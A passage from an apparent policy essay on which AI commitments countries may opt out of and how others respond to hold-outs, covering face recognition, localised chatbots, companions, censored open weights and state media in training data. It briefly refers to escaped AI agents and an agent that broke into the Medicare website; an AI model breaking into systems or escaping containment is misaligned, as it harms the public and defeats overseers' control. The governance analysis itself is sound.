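Better incident reports could settle part of the dispute. Years without a disaster are weak evidence, but near misses are more common and so more informative. Suppose people who rate the risk low think that 1% of the agents that get into a critical system cause a disaster, while people who rate it high think 10% do. If 50 agents got in and none caused a disaster, the first group would have given that outcome a probability of about 60%, and the second only about 0.5%. People who rate the risk low have a good reason to support compulsory reporting, even if they oppose every other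 safeguard, because the reports could prove them right.

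## Applying the test to value choices said to be domestic

Governments often insist that a choice about AI is theirs alone to make. The choice may concern police cameras, how a chatbot should speak about religion, what children may do online, or what a model may reveal about the government. Dennis and colleagues similarly left data privacy and bias mostly to national rules.

Some of these choices affect only the country that makes them. A police camera on a Dublin lamp post scans only people in Dublin. But if a company trains its government's rules into a model and publishes the weights, anyone in the world can download them, and the rules can affect people wherever the model is used. Governments and companies can sometimes limit a model's effects to one territory, but doing so costs money.

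### Police cameras in Ireland and Denmark

The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person. Ireland and Denmark don't have to follow the ban. The Act's preamble records their exemptions in two paragraphs, which the European Commission publishes as *Recital 40* for Ireland and *Recital 41* for Denmark. Where police and criminal justice are concerned, the exemptions cover:

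- the ban on live face recognition, and the conditions attached to its exceptions;
- a ban on predicting from somebody's profile whether they will commit a crime;
- a ban on using faces or other bodily data to infer things like race or political opinions;
- a duty to get approval from a court or similar authority for a face search of recorded footage.

Neither Ireland's exemption nor Denmark's was designed for AI. Ireland's comes from a treaty protocol that reflected Britain and Ireland's wish to keep control of policing and criminal justice, as the law firm William Fry explains in *Ireland's AI Act Exemptions*. The protocol lets Ireland join EU measures in this field case by case. Denmark generally stays out of them unless it negotiates a separate agreement, and its voters rejected an Irish-style arrangement in a 2015 referendum.

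So far the exemptions have made less difference than one might expect. In December 2025 the Irish government promised in *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures government approval to publish legislation* that a planned law on live identification would comply with Article 5 of the AI Act, which contains the ban that Ireland could ignore. Sweden has no exemption, yet its parliament authorised live face recognition for serious crimes, kidnappings and threats to life from July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. The common rule allows a good deal of scanning, so an exemption adds less harm than the word "ban" suggests.

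Denmark's face recognition cameras also scan foreigners. Biometric Update's *Denmark police deploy facial recognition to fight Swedish gang violence* reported that Denmark turned to the technology partly because gang violence was spilling over from Sweden. Some of the people the police hope to find are therefore Swedes. A Swedish nurse who commutes to Copenhagen may also pass the cameras every day, though she has no vote on them. But she is in Denmark when they scan her, and Danish law already governs how she drives and what she may carry there. If visitors' home governments could veto the laws that apply to them, no country that admits visitors could make its own criminal law. The nurse's protection has to come from the human rights floor, which covers everybody in the country.

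Denmark may have trouble meeting that floor. The Danish think tank Justitia, in *Ansigtsgenkendelsesteknologi*, told parliament that the rules under which police would use facial recognition lacked the clear legal basis that human rights law requires. Since the complaint comes from inside the country, it can't be dismissed as foreign rivalry.

### When the pictures travel

Police data can cross borders. For years EU police forces have searched one another's DNA, fingerprint and vehicle records through a system called Prüm. Its successor, Prüm II, adds facial images and a central router for the requests. Ireland decided to join and will share the facial images of suspects and convicted criminals, according to Biometric Update's *Ireland to share face biometrics with EU to tackle crime*. It had little real choice. In a 2022 debate in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, a speaker warned that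 staying out would also end the cooperation Ireland already had.

Suppose Irish police, without a judge's approval, search for a match to a blurred picture from a shop camera, using software that wrongly matches one innocent face in a million. Searching 500,000 Irish images would produce half a false match on average, while searching 20 million images held by other countries would produce 20. Nearly everyone wrongly matched would be in another country's files, and a woman in Lyon might have to explain where she was on the evening of the crime.

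Recital 40 seems to deal with this by exempting Ireland only where it is not bound by the EU rules on the form of police cooperation in question. By joining Prüm II, Ireland has apparently brought itself back under the AI Act's safeguards for that exchange. This is the natural reading, but the recital's wording is convoluted enough that lawyers could dispute it. Denmark's exemption has no such condition, though the externality test would require one.

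A newer Irish law tests the same boundary. The *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026*, which the Oireachtas passed in July, lets the Irish police, the Gardaí, use software to find a person's appearances across recorded footage. In their own cases, they may use it only for offences that carry at least five years in prison, for state security and for missing persons. A late amendment also lets them use it for any criminal offence when they cooperate with foreign police.

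The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat* argues that this turns Ireland into a loophole. Suppose a French detective wants to follow a protester who sprayed a slogan on a wall. He could send the footage to Dublin, where the Gardaí could use it to trace the protester without needing a judge's approval in either country. The Gist attributes the loophole to the Irish Act's term "biometric analysis", which the AI Act doesn't use. McLaughlin (2025) also found it unclear how the AI Act would classify such analysis, in a briefing for Irish legislators titled *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*.

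This route to harm may be narrower than the critics fear, because the Gardaí can analyse only material they obtained in an investigation, the analysis must be necessary and proportionate, and a person must review the results. France could also protect its people by forbidding its own police to send footage abroad for this purpose. Still, if Ireland's exemption lets another country's police avoid their own judges, it is no longer a purely domestic choice.

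Ireland and Denmark may keep their own rules for cameras at home, because the people scanned are there and minimum human rights standards protect them. Neither country should be exempt from commitments on searching shared databases or running searches for foreign police, because they concern people elsewhere. A country can honour these commitments without changing anything about its cameras.

### Chatbots with local manners

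Few countries can build a frontier model, so many want a local version of an existing one. OpenAI is piloting a ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum. It has also reportedly worked with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version suited to the dialect, culture and laws of the United Arab Emirates (eWeek, *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, 2026).

Under OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localised versions may use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect local norms. In ChatGPT, localisation may affect tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. Some limits apply to every use of the company's models, including bans on helping with persecution, mass surveillance or attempts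 to keep people out of civic life.

A local version could assume that a wedding will be alcohol-free and refuse to joke about a prophet. But if somebody asked how many journalists were in prison, it would have to give the same number as any other version or admit that the law prevented it from answering.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulation requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Both this approach and OpenAI's let a government remove lawful facts from a chatbot. OpenAI's differs mainly in promising that users will know about the removal, but that promise covers only products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. If a ministry built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, the bans on persecution and surveillance would still apply, but the promise of labels wouldn't.

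Whether a local version stays local depends on how the developer assigns it. Nearly everyone who would choose an Estonian version lives in Estonia, but the Emirates have only a small share of the world's Arabic speakers. If OpenAI gave the Emirati version to everyone who wrote in Arabic, a student in Tunis would get answers shaped by Emirati law. Assigning versions by the user's location or account would prevent this.

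Whether a value choice stays domestic also depends on how the developer implements it. A developer can keep local rules within one country by putting them in the instructions that a shared model receives with each question, or in a filter that checks the answers. But if the developer retrains the shared model to satisfy one government, users everywhere get the change.

Disapproval from abroad doesn't count against a local version, for the reasons Sen and Dworkin gave. But silence can harm people in other countries when it hides a danger. In *DeepSeek for healthcare*, researchers asked a Chinese model about the government's past failures in public health, and it replied that it was important to focus on positive achievements. The researchers compare this reply with early 2020, when Chinese authorities reported no clear evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people and stopped doctors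 from sharing evidence that it did.

If a new disease broke out in a country whose chatbots avoided embarrassing news, local doctors might recognise it a week late. During that week, travellers could carry the disease to any country with a direct flight, so the chatbots' silence would count as cross-border harm.

Countries can therefore opt out of nearly all commitments about local chatbots, as long as the developer assigns the chatbots by users' location and they don't suppress warnings about dangers that can spread across borders. OpenAI's promise of easy access to "safety-critical information" partly covers such warnings, but a company can change its policy at any time. Members of a code who want to rely on that promise should write it into the code.

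Separate versions cost money, and the cost per user is highest in small countries. Suppose a developer spends $1 million a year to test a local version properly. That is two cents per user in a country with 50 million users, but $10 per user in a country with 100,000. A company might decline to make a version for the smaller country, or make one and skip the tests. People there would then get an AI that follows another country's customs.

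### Children and AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend or a romantic partner. Countries already disagree about most parts of growing up, and they can also reasonably disagree about how old a companion's users should be, whether it may flirt with a 16-year-old, and what it must do when a child mentions suicide.

Domestic consent to these choices is weak, because the children who live with the result can't vote. Like minorities harmed at home, they have to rely on the human rights floor for protection. That protection is fairly strong for children, since every UN member except the United States has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

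A companion service can also reach children in countries that never agreed to its rules. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the San Francisco company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app didn't check users' ages. The authority later fined the company €5 million. Italy could do this because Luka was easy to find and wanted Italian customers. Enforcement would have been harder for a small country, or against a company with no assets in Europe.

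Suppose a country exempts its AI companion companies from a shared duty to respond properly when users talk about self-harm. If the exemption leads to grave harm for one in 100,000 child users each year, a service with three million child users abroad would gravely harm 30 of them a year. These figures are invented, and nobody can yet give reliable ones. But the link between the exemption and the harm is direct, and the people of the children's own countries had no say in the exemption.

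The commitment can be split in two. A country may decide how its companies treat children who live there, but when those companies serve a child abroad, they should follow the rules of the place where she lives. Parents abroad have grounds to object when a company recruits their own teenagers, but not when teenagers in the exempt country have AI girlfriends. Without the duty to follow the rules where the child lives, companion companies could move to the most permissive country and serve everyone else from there.

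To follow the child's home rules, the company must know roughly how old she is and where she lives. Adults then have to prove their age as well, perhaps with an identity document that the company might leak. Some children will also disguise their location, but if the checks stop nine in ten, the company has taken reasonable care, which is what the no-harm rule requires.

Sexual images are different because the victim need not use the service. The EU has banned AI systems from generating child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent since 2 December 2026, according to Ireland's Department of Enterprise. If a country opted out and limited such a tool to its own residents, one of them could still upload a photograph of a schoolgirl in Porto, and the generated image could be on her classmates' phones by the afternoon. A country therefore shouldn't be able to opt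 out of this ban. An exemption would fail the human rights floor even if every victim lived in that country.

### Censorship in a model that anyone can download

The companion company could at least check who its users were. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't do even that.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so on paper its censorship of chatbots is domestic. A filter on a company's servers in Hangzhou doesn't affect copies of the model run elsewhere. But a company may train the model itself to avoid forbidden subjects, and training one model is cheaper than training a separate one for use abroad. If the company publishes the weights, people in other countries who run the model get one trained to avoid those subjects too.

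The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 and reported that they repeated misleading official Chinese narratives about four times as often as American models did. The US competes with China, so the agency's choice of questions deserves some suspicion. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives a less one-sided picture. It compared how models rated political figures and found that a model's region of origin influenced the ratings, through its training data, its languages and the local rules on what it could say. American models carry their makers' outlook abroad too. If a foreign outlook counted as harm, no country could export models or films.

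American firms have adopted Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service relied heavily on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A guest who wants a refund for a broken boiler isn't harmed if the model won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The same model might do harm if a newsroom used it to summarise Chinese history or a hospital used it to follow an outbreak, and the company that publishes the weights doesn't know which of these uses it is supplying.

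People abroad can also change the models they download. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Publishing a model's weights spreads its censorship, but also lets outsiders find and remove it, which they can't do with a service that runs only on the developer's servers. Few users could retrain a model themselves, but most can use a retrained version that someone else publishes.

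A refusal is usually a mild harm because the user notices it and can ask another model. A slanted answer is worse because she may not notice it. Labeling a model with what its makers removed can therefore eliminate the externality, because it gives people who choose the model a say in the effect that they would otherwise lack.

A country may therefore opt out of a commitment not to censor its models, and may even let its companies export censored ones. But it shouldn't be able to opt out of a duty to disclose the known restrictions in a model it publishes for the world. This is a closer call than the others, since most undisclosed restrictions would do no serious harm. The argument for requiring disclosure is that a general-purpose model can end up in uses where a restriction would do serious harm, and the people affected can guard against it only if they know about it. Members should also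 assume that an exemption for censorship will be permanent, because a government that wants one is unlikely to lose interest in it.

The verdict on domestic censorship will bother many readers. China signed the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression, but never ratified it, so the treaty doesn't raise China's human rights floor. The other members can criticise the censorship, but under the test they can't refuse an exemption because of it.

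### State media in everybody else's models

A government can influence the output of AI models without exporting or even building one. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that a government's control of its domestic press can affect foreign companies' models through their training text. They ran six studies, five of them on China.

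The study used two collections of what it calls state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. It compared their phrasing with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking a list of addresses.

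The companies don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it. The researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

In the third study, an experiment, the team took Llama 2, a small open model with little Chinese in its training data, and trained it further on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics, or on ordinary Chinese web text. All three made its answers about China more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. When asked whether China was an autocracy,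 the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country.

In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which answered a question in Chinese and which answered one in English. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so about half the time. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked.

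The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more the answers favoured its government when the prompts were in its own language rather than English. The result held with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language. A later audit of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries found the same pattern, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*.

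The six studies fit together well, but the link to commercial models is still indirect. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations and that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. The 75.3% figure shows how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, and a more favourable answer isn't always less accurate. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

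These answers complicate the externality test because their influence follows the language rather than a territory or a particular model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so many of the people who question them in Chinese live elsewhere. In the Llama experiment, the effect on other languages was largest in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan.

Yet there is no AI exemption to refuse, because China's control of its newspapers is not a commitment about AI, and the developers whose models train on the coverage are mostly American. The rule against covert campaigns, which no country may opt out of, covers a government that floods the web with fake accounts to mislead foreign voters, but not one that publishes openly. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, found that Russia's English-language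 outlets cover world affairs broadly while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine, and that the two take opposite positions on Crimea. Readers of a Russian outlet can see who publishes it, but a chatbot trained on its articles may repeat their claims without naming the publisher.

Developers are better placed than governments to fix this, but deleting state media could also do damage. According to the same dataset, it makes up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, a language that already has little. Removing it all might leave Uyghur speakers with a less slanted but worse chatbot. A country could reasonably want its developers to weigh slant against quality differently from its neighbours, and on present evidence the harm abroad is too uncertain to justify stopping it.

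### The price of keeping effects at home

Several of these choices become optional only if somebody contains their effects or tells foreigners about them.

| Choice | What its effects follow | What makes it optional | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police cameras on a country's own streets | Territory | Nothing further, above the human rights floor | Falls on people in the country |
| Face searches of shared police data | The data | Not optional | Police need approval for more searches |
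| Chatbot manners and limits on speech | The user's location, if the developer arranges it | Separate versions, with warnings of danger left in | Small countries may get no version |
| Rules for AI companions | The service | Following the rules where each child lives | Adults have to prove their age |
| Sexual images of children, or of people without consent | The image | Not optional | Few legitimate uses lost |
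| Censorship trained into published weights | The model | Disclosure of known restrictions | The government has to admit to them |

A government could avoid the last harm by offering its censored models only as a domestic service, without releasing the weights, but that would harm people abroad in another way. A clinic in rural Ghana with a poor internet connection may depend on a free model that it can run on its own computer, and the model's answers about Xi Jinping may not matter to its work. Step one requires counting what this clinic and others like it would lose if the weights were unavailable, so disclosure is usually better than keeping the models at home.

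Disclosure has limits too. Although a developer can label refusals, because it knows which subjects it told the model to avoid, it can't label a slant that the model absorbed from millions of web pages, because nobody knows which sentences the slant affected. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the documentation before passing them on. The duty would therefore work best with a test that outsiders could repeat, and Waight's team has more or less supplied one. An inspector can put the same questions to a model in two languages, or to a local version and the global one, and ask judges who don't know which is which to compare the answers.

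## What to do when a country stays out

The members of a code can refuse a country an exemption that would seriously harm people abroad, but the country can still ignore the rule. A country that never joined can ignore the whole code. There is no world police force to make either country contain its AI agents.

Members' responses can range from offering a friendly bargain to cutting the country off. How far they may go depends partly on whether the country has wronged them. Any government may withhold a favour it never owed, such as the loan of its AI evaluators, without justifying itself. International lawyers call this *retorsion*. A government may break an obligation, such as a promise to keep tariffs low, only in response to a wrong, and the response must be proportionate and must not involve force. Lawyers call this a *countermeasure*.

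A country that never signed the code hasn't broken it. But the no-harm rule binds countries whether or not they sign anything, and a country breaks it by failing to take due care over a serious danger to its neighbours. If it does, the members can consider countermeasures. If the country only lets its police use cameras that the members dislike, it has not wronged them, so they can withhold favours but not take countermeasures.

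### An opt-out on conditions

The mildest response is to let the country opt out on terms that keep the harm from crossing its borders. For instance, it might keep its own testing rules if its laboratories test AI agents off the internet and let foreign inspectors confirm this.

The European Union has general rules for a related situation, called *enhanced cooperation*, in which some members want to go ahead without the rest. The rules are in *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under Article 326, the smaller group may not undermine the internal market, discriminate in trade between members or distort competition. Under Article 327, the group must respect the rights and obligations of the countries that stay out, and those countries may not impede the group. Other articles let outsiders join the discussions without a vote,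 require participants to pay the costs, and keep membership open to any EU country that later meets the conditions.

Britain relied on these protections when eleven members, including Germany and France, got permission in 2013 to create a common tax on financial transactions. Under the European Commission's plan, a London bank that traded with a Frankfurt bank could have owed the tax, even though Britain had stayed out. Britain asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the permission. It argued that the tax would have effects outside the eleven countries, contrary to Article 327, and would impose costs on countries that had stayed out, contrary to Article 332, as Tax Journal's *UK’s action against financial transaction tax fails* explains.

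The Court dismissed the case in April 2014 because the permission contained nothing about the tax itself. Britain had accepted that it might be suing too early but wanted to preserve its right to challenge the tax later, according to the Court's press release, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *CJEU rules on UK appeal against draft plans for FTT* (2014). The eleven countries never agreed on a tax, so the Court never decided whether such a tax would have harmed Britain unlawfully.

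A court can annul a tax and order refunds, so it is reasonable to wait for the details before challenging one. An escaped AI agent, however, might do harm that no court can reverse. The members of an AI code should therefore settle the conditions of an exemption, and let neighbouring countries challenge it, before it begins. They will need another response for a government that won't accept any conditions.

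### Liability and compensation

If members can't prevent the harm, they can try to make somebody pay for it. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that research on responsible AI has concentrated on prevention and neglected compensation, especially across borders. In 2023 an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Even this small case raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and whose law should apply. The law is also unsettled when a South-East Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

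Tran looks for solutions in other risky fields. Nuclear power treaties impose *strict liability*, so a reactor's operator pays for an accident even if it did nothing wrong. They also *channel* claims to the operator, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance covers at least the first €700 million, the operator's government at least another €500 million, and the member countries together at least €300 million more. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international scheme compensated people injured by vaccines, including those in countries with weak courts, without making them prove fault.

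A country outside a liability treaty can often avoid paying for the harm it causes abroad. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union belonged to a treaty on liability for space objects and eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. Eight years later, the Chernobyl reactor spread fallout over much of Europe. The Soviet Union had joined neither of the main nuclear liability conventions and paid other countries nothing, so the British government had to compensate its own sheep farmers.

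The three nuclear layers add up to at least €1.5 billion, enough to cover many hacked banks. But the hypothetical accident from step two would cost people abroad $9 trillion, about 5,000 times as much. If the accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a fair premium for insuring the foreign losses is $9 billion a year. Without interest, a fund that saved these premiums would take 1,000 years to collect $9 trillion, and the accident could happen in the first year. Governments would have to promise to pay the rest, which is more than the US federal government spends in a year. They would probably have to borrow it just after the accident had damaged their own economies.

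Compulsory insurance could still be useful because companies would have to pay for it in advance. A company that gains $2 billion a year by dropping a safeguard wouldn't do so if the premium were $9 billion. Without insurance, a company can lose only what it owns, so one worth $500 billion would lose no more from a $10 trillion accident than from a $500 billion one.

If the yearly chance of the accident were only 0.01%, the premium would be $0.9 billion, and the company could pay it and still gain $1.1 billion. In step two, this exemption made the world richer but put foreigners at risk without compensating them. Guaranteed compensation would fix that problem for lost property, but not for lost lives.

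Tran doesn't propose a specific institution and doubts that rivals such as the United States and China would agree on one. It is also unclear who should pay. A reactor operator is usually a large company, but a start-up that adapts somebody else's model may have almost no money. Public money could fill the gap, but then taxpayers would cover the losses while the companies kept the profits. Channelling liability to the developer seems right when its own agent escapes, but it's much harder to say who should pay when a stranger misuses a model whose weights anyone can download.

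### Reaching foreign companies through the market

A country can regulate a foreign developer that wants to do business there, even if the developer's own government refuses to. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, suggested that a British law could cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. This is close to the externality test from the point of view of the country at risk. They also warned Britain against asserting too much power abroad. They wanted it to rely on foreign regulators' assurances when these are credible and intervene directly only in emergencies.

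This could help even when the dangerous system isn't for sale. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare website was internal, but OpenAI also has customers in Australia, so the Australian government could make access to those customers depend on how the company contains its agents in California. It would have no such leverage over a laboratory that sells nothing in Australia.

The global minimum tax uses the same kind of leverage. More than 135 countries and territories agreed in 2021 that multinational companies with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a tax haven that charges 5%. The haven collects €5 million, which leaves €10 million to reach the minimum (ignoring an allowance for staff and buildings). Three sets of countries may collect it, in this order:

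1. The haven may charge the extra €10 million itself.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the company has its headquarters may collect it.
3. If neither does, the other countries where the company operates may collect it between them.

The last rule is the backstop. It lets other countries tax what a hold-out leaves untaxed, so the haven no longer attracts companies by charging 5% and loses revenue to other governments if it tries. Several havens have raised their taxes, and Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large windfalls, according to a Financial Times story discussed by Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*

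Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025, complaining that it allowed "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income". At least thirty countries planned to have the backstop in place by the end of that year, and Congress was considering a retaliatory tax on investors from countries whose taxes it thought were discriminatory, according to Simmons & Simmons' *G7 statement on application of Pillar Two to US*. In June the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from the headquarters rule and the backstop. In return, the United States dropped the retaliatory tax (Reuters, 2025).

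The wider group of 147 countries and territories adopted the exemption in January 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains that any country can qualify if it taxes companies at a nominal rate of at least 20%, has a suitable minimum tax at home, and taxes its companies' foreign profits. There must also be no material risk that the companies' effective rate falls below 15%. At the time, only the United States was listed as qualifying. American companies still owe the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned there. The group will review the arrangement by 2029.

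The tax therefore survives in 2026 with a much weaker backstop. Clausing argues in *The future of US international corporate tax reform* that the exemption has increased tax competition and made it easier for companies to avoid tax. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* quotes one campaigner as saying that the deal "waters down and preserves" the minimum tax, which seems a fair description.

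Under an AI version of the backstop, other countries could run the tests that a hold-out didn't require and bill the developer. A company would gain little by moving to the hold-out, because it would still face the tests wherever it wanted to sell. But taxing a profit a year late recovers nearly all the money, while testing a model before it goes on sale abroad doesn't undo any harm it caused during development.

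### Trade measures against outsiders

Members can also restrict trade with the country that stays out. The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A country that kept making CFCs would have benefited from other countries' cuts while selling CFCs to those countries' former customers. The treaty therefore banned members from importing CFCs from non-members, and later from exporting CFCs to them or importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

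The treaty exempted outsiders from these bans if they could show that they met its limits. It also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member had joined by 2009, and countries have now phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the trade bans. Scott Barrett, who compared smallpox eradication with other global problems, gives them much of the credit. Under the bans, a country that stayed out would lose access to members' markets. The threat was credible because a ban also protected members' own companies from cheaper foreign rivals. But the fund mattered to China and India, and chemical companies had found substitutes.

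Advanced chips are physical goods made by a few companies, so a ban on selling them to a hold-out's laboratories might work similarly. A ban on importing the hold-out's models would be harder to enforce, because anyone can download published weights.

Detecting violations would also be harder. In 2018 scientists found that the level of one CFC in the air was falling more slowly than expected, and a year later they traced at least 40% of the new emissions to eastern China. Production fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. An AI laboratory that stops containing its agents leaves no trace in the air, so other countries may not notice until an agent escapes.

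Trade bans also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. If a ban on chips stops hospitals in a country that stays out from running a diagnostic model, patients suffer for their government's decision. A ban limited to the computing power needed for frontier training would hurt fewer people.

### Pressure and exclusion

The most severe response short of force is to exclude the holdout from a whole field. India never signed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 they generally refused to sell nuclear equipment to countries that wouldn't open all their nuclear sites to inspectors.

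Exclusion from nuclear trade held back India's nuclear power industry, but India tested weapons again in 1998 and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008, under American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against exporting to countries that don't accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military programmes and open its civilian reactors to inspectors. After more than thirty years of pressure, the exporters had settled for something close to a conditional opt-out.

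A country that stays out of an AI agreement might lose access to advanced chips, cloud computing and joint research. This could slow its AI development, but the members would also know less about what its laboratories were doing. Engineers who no longer meet their foreign colleagues can't easily warn them about an escaped agent. The members should therefore keep a channel open for reporting incidents, even during a dispute.

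### A hold-out too powerful to compel

None of these measures would reliably work against the United States or China, which can retaliate and have most of the frontier laboratories. A large majority can do little against such countries, as shown by the November 2026 talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which use AI to select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

Most armies buy weapons to use against foreigners, so a badly controlled weapon will usually harm people abroad. A country defending itself may have a right to harm the soldiers who attack it, but not to let a machine attack foreign civilians it has mistaken for soldiers. Under the externality test, there is therefore a strong case for making a rule that requires human control compulsory.

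More than 100 governments had said they wanted binding rules. Seven of them, led by countries such as Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. The talks ended on 21 November with a plan to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to make it binding (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

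In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, but by Friday night they were offering "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he isn't neutral. At about two in the morning, a new draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to these words, and they had been removed by half past three. By his account, the United States had also helped to weaken the text, although its treasury secretary said that same month that Trump and Xi wanted humans to take part in military decisions that use AI.

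Someone could conclude from Geneva and the minimum tax that a country's power determines which commitments it can opt out of, regardless of the harm. Under the minimum tax, Jersey raised its taxes while the United States got an exemption. In Geneva, the majority had the better argument about harm but gave up nearly everything it had asked for.

This is probably a good prediction of what powerful countries will do in the next few years, but the outcome in Geneva is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Under the Convention's consensus rule, Panama could have blocked the text just as Russia did, so the result partly reflects that rule. Russia's power matters more outside the negotiations, because a majority vote wouldn't have made it give up any drones.

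Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as Løvold urges. They did this with landmines after a conference of the same Convention produced only limited restrictions in 1996. A year later, willing countries agreed on a complete ban, which more than 160 have joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Such a treaty can still influence a powerful country that stays out. The United States made hardly any use of antipersonnel mines for the next two decades, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But a dangerous country outside the treaty can also drive members away. In 2025, five members that border Russia decided to leave because they feared an invasion.

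On the other reading of these cases, the test still determines the duties of a country that stays out, even when nobody can enforce them. A country that refuses an AI containment rule still has to take due care over its laboratories, warn others when a danger escapes from them, and answer for the damage.

Some powerful countries have refused to pay what they owed. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law, including by laying mines near Nicaragua's ports, and owed reparations. The United States rejected the judgment and never paid, and Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991.

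Even so, knowing what a hold-out owes is useful because it affects what the other countries ask for. For example, the other governments granted the American tax exemption under threat, but they wrote it as a set of conditions that any country could try to meet, with a date for checking the results. If they had declared the minimum tax optional instead, every tax haven could have claimed the right to opt out.

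A similar arrangement for AI might excuse American laboratories from the common tests if American law required tests that protected foreigners equally well. It would be harder to police than the tax version, because inspectors would need access to the laboratories, and a powerful country may refuse it.

If a country does refuse, the members can start by seeking the commitments that would prevent the most harm abroad for the least sacrifice. Warning others about escaped agents, for example, requires little of a government, which would want the same warning about agents that escape from its rivals. The members can also protect themselves by securing their hospital networks and preparing for epidemics. They would be paying for a risk that somebody else created, but they wouldn't need the hold-out's consent.

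### When the members are the ones to fear

In the weapons talks, a majority faced powerful hold-outs. But a rich group of members can also bully a weak country that stays out. The members write the rules, decide which harms are serious, and control access to the markets that outsiders need. They could call a poor country's cheap model a threat to the world when it mainly threatens their companies' profits.

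The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to another's power to interfere at will. On his account, a slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any moment. Similarly, if the members can close their markets to a small country whenever they like, they dominate it even if they never close them. Tran describes a less deliberate version of the problem. If an AI liability treaty required as much insurance as nuclear liability treaties do, it could exclude countries with little capital, however careful they were.

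This is a strong objection to letting members enforce the test as they please, but a weaker one to the test itself. Small countries such as Barbados are the most exposed to harm from laboratories abroad and the least able to prevent it. Without an agreed test, rich countries could still close their markets, with less need to justify doing so.

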